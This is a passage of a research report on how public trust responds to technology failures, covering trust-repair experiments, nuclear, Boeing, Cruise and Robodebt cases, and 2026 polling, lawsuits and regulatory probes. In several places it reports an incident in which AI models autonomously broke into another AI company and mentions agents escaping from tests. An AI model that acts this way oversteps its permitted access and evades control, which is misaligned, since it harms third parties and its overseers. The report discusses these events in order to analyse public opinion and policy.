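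Studies differ somewhat on which explanations best restore trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites one study in which blaming something outside the robot was the most effective explanation, while *WSM-Aware HRI* cites others that support accepting responsibility. An operator should give whichever explanation is true. If a company blames a power cut for its software's failure and investigators later find a fault in the software, the company will have given a false explanation on top of the original failure. Apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate, and in one study of repeated failures no strategy fully restored trust.

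*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about what sort of apology suited an invented answer. The study did not include a version with no apology, so it can't show whether apologising helped. A language model's explanation may also be wrong, so after a triage failure, hospital managers would do better to explain the cause themselves once investigators have confirmed it.

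In *Trust in Times of Cyber Crisis*, Nowak and Distel studied how five German towns tried to restore trust after a cyberattack on an IT supplier they shared. This case is much closer to a failure of a critical service than a robot's apology is, but a case study of five towns can't show how much trust would have recovered without those efforts.

The least studied question is how long the loss of trust lasts. Dietvorst, Longoni, Manoli and their colleagues all recorded people's first reactions, and the German researchers carried out a single survey, so nobody knows yet whether these effects fade in a day or last for years. Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again weeks or months later.

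### From a short story to a national event

A severe national incident would differ from these experiments in ways that could make the loss of trust much larger or somewhat smaller.

In Germany, only 58% of the people surveyed could pick out the hospital attack from a list of possible local events, even after heavy media coverage. If knowing about the attack lowered a person's confidence by 0.2 points, average confidence across the state fell by only about 0.12. By contrast, almost everyone would hear about an incident that killed hundreds of people, and the news would continue for months. Investigators might also correct their account several times, and each correction could look like another failure.

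Someone who reads a short story in an experiment has little else to go on, whereas people reacting to a real incident also have their own experience of AI. Most of the experiments described here involved benefit calculators, forecasting models or imaginary assistants, and many participants had probably never used anything similar. People who use several AI products may be better at telling them apart, but they may also know that many products run on the same few models, which would be a good reason to generalise from one to another.

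The experiments don't show what happens to trust while the cause of a failure is in dispute, because the researchers usually state the cause. After a real blackout, people might hear it blamed on a cyberattack, a software fault and a failed transformer in the same day. Some would blame AI before there was any evidence, and others would never accept that AI was responsible.

People often rely on systems they don't trust, so a loss of trust may not reduce use by much. But Longoni's participants became more reluctant to apply for benefits, which suggests that some people would go without help they need. Nurses, dispatchers and plant operators have more choice than the public because they can overrule or ignore the AI. A loss of trust might therefore show up first among staff, where a public opinion survey would miss it.

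Trust in AI would probably fall after a severe incident that AI had clearly caused, and some of that loss would probably spread to unrelated systems. Scaling up the effects of a story about disability benefits would not give a reliable estimate of how far trust would fall.

### When lower trust is the right response

People are right to lose trust in a system that proves unreliable, but the same error can justify a large loss of trust in one system and almost none in another.

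Suppose a company says its triage model makes a dangerous mistake on one call in 10,000. A hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that the real rate is one in 100. If the model makes one dangerous mistake in its first 100 calls, the chance that the real rate is one in 100 rises from 10% to about 81%. The hospital should stop relying on the model until someone finds out why it made the mistake. But if the model has already handled a million calls with about 100 such mistakes, the hospital learns almost nothing from one more.

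Whether one AI system's failure is a good reason to distrust others depends on what the systems have in common. Longoni and colleagues consider it an overreaction to distrust one state's algorithm because another state's made mistakes, since the states probably use different software. In the triage scenario, all the vendors' products ran on one model, so the public would be right to suspect them all. Telling people that the products are different would restore trust but mislead them. Even separate models can share errors, as the forecasting tests showed, so some wider caution is reasonable until hospitals have checked their own systems.

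Lower trust is also the right response if an operator hid the failure, can't explain it or lacked a safeguard it had advertised. These facts are evidence about the operator as well as the software, so people have good reason to doubt the operator's other assurances.

Distrusting an AI model does harm when the alternative is worse. If a model misses five heart attacks in every 1,000 and nurses working alone miss eight, a hospital that abandons the model after a widely reported death will miss three more per 1,000. Before abandoning the model for good, the hospital should compare both error rates on the same patients. It may still need to switch the model off for a few days during the comparison, because the failure could mean the model's old error rate no longer holds.

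Regulators could help people make these judgements by publishing how often each system fails, how often the staff it replaces fail, and which systems share a model. Some of those figures would lower trust. If a hospital's software is unreliable, patients are safer when staff know that and check the software's answers.

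## What past technology accidents and the incidents of 2026 show about trust

The experiments on trust recorded people's first reactions, so they can't show how long a loss of trust lasts or how it affects a technology. Real accidents can show this if someone measured opinion, use or policy before and after. Of five well-known failures, only the two nuclear accidents clearly reduced support for a whole technology. The others mostly damaged one company or one programme. In the United States, opinion of AI was getting worse before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and polls show no sharp change afterwards.

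| Failure | Measure | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Americans who approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) | 57% (2008) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The same | 57% (2008) | 43% (2011) | Not compared |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Well-educated Japanese who trust their government | 51% (2010) | 25% (2011) | Not compared |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Passengers on airlines serving the US | 1.01bn (2018) | 1.05bn (2019) | Pandemic |
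| Cruise, 2023 | US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car | 68% (early 2023) | 66% (early 2024) | 61% (early 2025) |
| Robodebt, 2016–2019 | Australians who think people in government can be trusted | 26% (2016) | 25% (2019) | 30% (2022) |

The figures come from CBS News polls on nuclear power, the Edelman Trust Barometer for Japan, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the motoring association AAA and the Australian Election Study.

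### Two nuclear accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania, melted about half of one reactor's core but released little radiation. The plant's owner at first played it down, and state and federal officials contradicted each other. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people evacuated. President Carter's commission concluded that the main health effect was mental stress, so confusing information probably did more immediate harm than the radiation.

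Approval of new nuclear plants fell by 23 points between polls taken before and after the Three Mile Island accident, but the polls were almost two years apart and approval may already have been falling. It fell further, to 34%, after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, so nobody can tell how long the effect of Three Mile Island alone lasted.

Orders for new American reactors were falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though people often blame the accident for ending reactor construction. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, mainly because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. After the accident they ordered none for almost three decades, but they finished many of the reactors they were already building, and the country's nuclear output more than doubled by 1990. The industry also set up its own inspection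 body, and its plants later ran much more reliably.

Fukushima was a far worse accident. An earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Trust in government fell, and trust in energy companies dropped from 75% to 29%. American approval of new nuclear plants fell too, although no American reactor was involved.

TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, avoided the word "meltdown" for about two months, and a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made because the company and its regulators had failed to prepare for a foreseeable disaster. The poor preparation and evasive statements probably explain much of the loss of trust in the company and the state, though more honesty would hardly have saved support for nuclear power after three meltdowns. By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors were shut down, and most have never restarted. Polls by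 the Asahi Shimbun newspaper first found majority support for restarting them in 2023.

### An aircraft, a robotaxi and a benefits system

The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to an AI failure, because its automated software acted on false data. When one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, the software repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots fought to raise it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, US regulators estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Grounding the aircraft then would have prevented the second crash, which killed 157 people.

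The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing more than US$20 billion, and the company admitted in a settlement that its employees had deceived regulators about the software. Air travel as a whole kept growing. That is only indirect evidence of trust, since many passengers have no practical alternative to flying and don't check which aircraft they will board. Regulators could ground the MAX while airlines flew other aircraft, so one bad design did not stop the industry.

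Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its business over an accident that killed nobody. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had not shown them video of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging to the officials.

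General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than US$10 billion. Cruise's rival Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 200,000 by February 2025. Fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise accident, and around the end of 2024 YouGov found that Americans were becoming more positive about them, though many were still sceptical. Cruise's handling of the accident seems to have hurt the company more than the accident itself, but the two effects are hard to separate because the fact Cruise concealed was also the most dangerous thing the car had done.

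AAA's figures also show that it is risky to draw conclusions about trust from one accident. Fear of self-driving cars rose from 63% to 73% after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but it also rose from 55% to 68% between early 2022 and early 2023, with no single accident to explain it.

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, did not use AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system would claim back benefits they had been entitled to. With most human checks gone, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

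Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful, yet it ran until 2019. A royal commission called it "crude and cruel" and heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to it. Its calculations were wrong from the start, but most of the harm came from officials continuing to use them after people had pointed out the mistake.

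Nationally, trust in government hardly changed during the Robodebt years. It was already at a record low when the scheme began, having fallen from 43% in 2007. Trust may have collapsed among the people who received false debts, but they made up only about one in 50 adults, too few for a national survey to detect the change.

How much people think a failed system has in common with others explains changes in opinion better than the death toll does. Opinion of nuclear power fell 23 points after Three Mile Island, which caused no established deaths, while passenger numbers rose after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed hundreds. This explanation also fits experiments in which distrust spread less between algorithms that participants knew were unrelated. Most people see one reactor as much like another, but they can blame a plane crash on Boeing or the dragging of a pedestrian on Cruise.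 Products built on the same AI model would be closer to the nuclear case.

### American opinion before and after July 2026

*OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI had admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face. The best comparison of public opinion before and after this news comes from two YouGov polls. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 65% in the poll of 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in the poll of 25 to 27 July.

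That difference is well within sampling error. The July poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and if the earlier poll's was similar, only a change of about five points or more would be statistically significant. The July poll was also taken only days after the news, when many people may not have heard it. Question wording can change the result by more than this difference, since a similar YouGov question in early May produced 71%.

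Other pollsters found similar shares before and after the break-in. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October. Any large and lasting effect of the break-in on answers to this question should have shown up by October.

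Public opinion may be shifting on other questions. Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 39% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. The three-point rise could be chance, and it came two months after the break-in, around the time Australia's prime minister revealed the attack on the Medicare portal. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also suggests that concern is growing.

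However, opinion of AI had already been getting worse for other reasons. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes, strongest among young adults. The break-in therefore cannot explain the whole difference in opinion between 2025 and late 2026.

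The longest polling series suggests that ChatGPT's release raised Americans' concern about AI more than any failure has so far. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after the release, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Pew's latest figures are from late June, so they can't show the effect of the summer's incidents.

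An average can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. Between the two YouGov polls, the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56%, while the share of independents rose from 59% to 65%. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks were very serious. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found confidence in AI at 46% in both late 2024 and summer 2026, although the party whose supporters were more confident had changed. Party loyalty may therefore affect how people respond to the next incident as much as the incident itself does.

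The polls on November's outages measure suspicion but don't show whether trust changed. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) also found 65% worried about major cyberattacks, including 27% very worried. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% of voters thought the failures were no coincidence, although the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link. Without October answers to the same questions, the polls can't show how much of this suspicion and worry the outages caused.

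Worry can also grow without any change in what people experience. Yafah Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 for the research group Epoch AI and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*).

### People keep using AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September, two months after the break-in became public. Tech.eu had reported over 800 million in October 2025, so use grew by up to half in a year. Two figures a year apart could miss a dip in July, but they would show a large and lasting loss of users. OpenAI's users are spread around the world, while most of the polls above cover only Americans.

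Within the United States, too, use and approval are moving in different directions. Pew Research Center (2026) found chatbot use rising while views of AI tilted negative. Even among heavy users, more expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade (34%) than positively (23%) in February and March, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Headlines on YouGov's *Technology & digital* page show a similar pattern for robotaxis, with impressions of Waymo worsening while more people consider using it.

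A government should therefore not expect an angry public to stop using AI without being told to.

### Courts, regulators and voters

The legal response has mostly targeted companies. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The accusation concerns how OpenAI prepared for trouble, much like the one Japan's parliamentary inquiry made against TEPCO. No court has yet ruled on California's claim.

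The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the reach of EU law, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the investigations could show that the EU needs a new rule to cover such tests.

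AI also became a prominent issue in the US midterm elections that November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those complaints have little to do with rogue agents. Voters were also familiar with the issue of data centres before the election. In October, ABC News reported public opposition to them in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature.

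Public demand for AI rules came before the summer's incidents. In a survey that ended in March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies by late September. The two questions are too different to show a rise. The incidents did give prosecutors and regulators something specific to investigate.

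### Would a severe incident stop AI or improve it?

One view is that a disaster would turn the public and governments against AI, and patients would lose systems that work. The best evidence for this comes from Japan, where the nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices and people used less heating. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that this led to about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, far more than anyone has attributed to radiation from the accident. A government that switched off accurate triage software everywhere because one product had failed could make the same mistake.

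The opposite view is that governments rarely act until something goes wrong, so a serious incident would bring the rules that AI needs. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support this view. Regulators had for years delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing, and in 2020 Congress tightened the process. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that disasters lead to new policy mainly where organised groups are ready to make use of them. AI now has many such groups, and some states already have incident-reporting laws that others could copy.

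But if lawmakers wait for a disaster before making rules, people are harmed first, and the rules may fit only that disaster. After the Hugging Face incident, lawmakers might concentrate on agents escaping from tests and neglect a shared triage model that gives wrong answers. Rules made after a scandal would not always have prevented it, either. Australia's Robodebt scheme was already illegal, and Australians needed someone able to stop it.

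In September most people polled wanted AI development slowed but not halted, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) adds that 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than keeping the country's lead, while 23% put the lead first. AI has not yet caused a severe national incident, and people might be less moderate after one that killed hundreds.

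The past cases tend to support the second view for AI as a whole and the first view for particular companies and uses. Waymo's robotaxi fleet grew even as Cruise's disappeared. China paused new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage in Wuhan, then resumed issuing them in some cities. A lasting general halt to AI seems unlikely because more than a billion people use it for many unrelated purposes, but a government could quite easily ban it from emergency dispatch, where trained staff are still available as an alternative.

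These five cases are weak evidence, because they are few and people remember them partly for their large effects. In 1966 part of the core melted in Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. That accident is much less famous than Three Mile Island, and utilities ordered record numbers of reactors in the following years. A fair sample would include many accidents like it and would probably show smaller effects on average. The five cases also come from different decades and countries, and their effects were measured in different ways, so nobody can combine them into an estimate of how far trust in AI would fall.

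They do suggest that a halt and better rules often go together. The MAX stayed grounded until regulators had approved new software and pilot training. Japan restarted two reactors in July 2012, but it set up a stricter regulator that September, and later restarts have needed its approval. The harm a pause does and how long it lasts are what matter to the public. Airlines could use other aircraft, whereas Japan had to burn more imported fuel for years.

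A pause in using AI could be hard to arrange. If 20 hospitals used the same faulty model for triage, ordering its provider to withdraw it would cause the outage that planners fear, unless staff had practised working without it. If the model were open-weight, someone would have to find every copy to stop its use.
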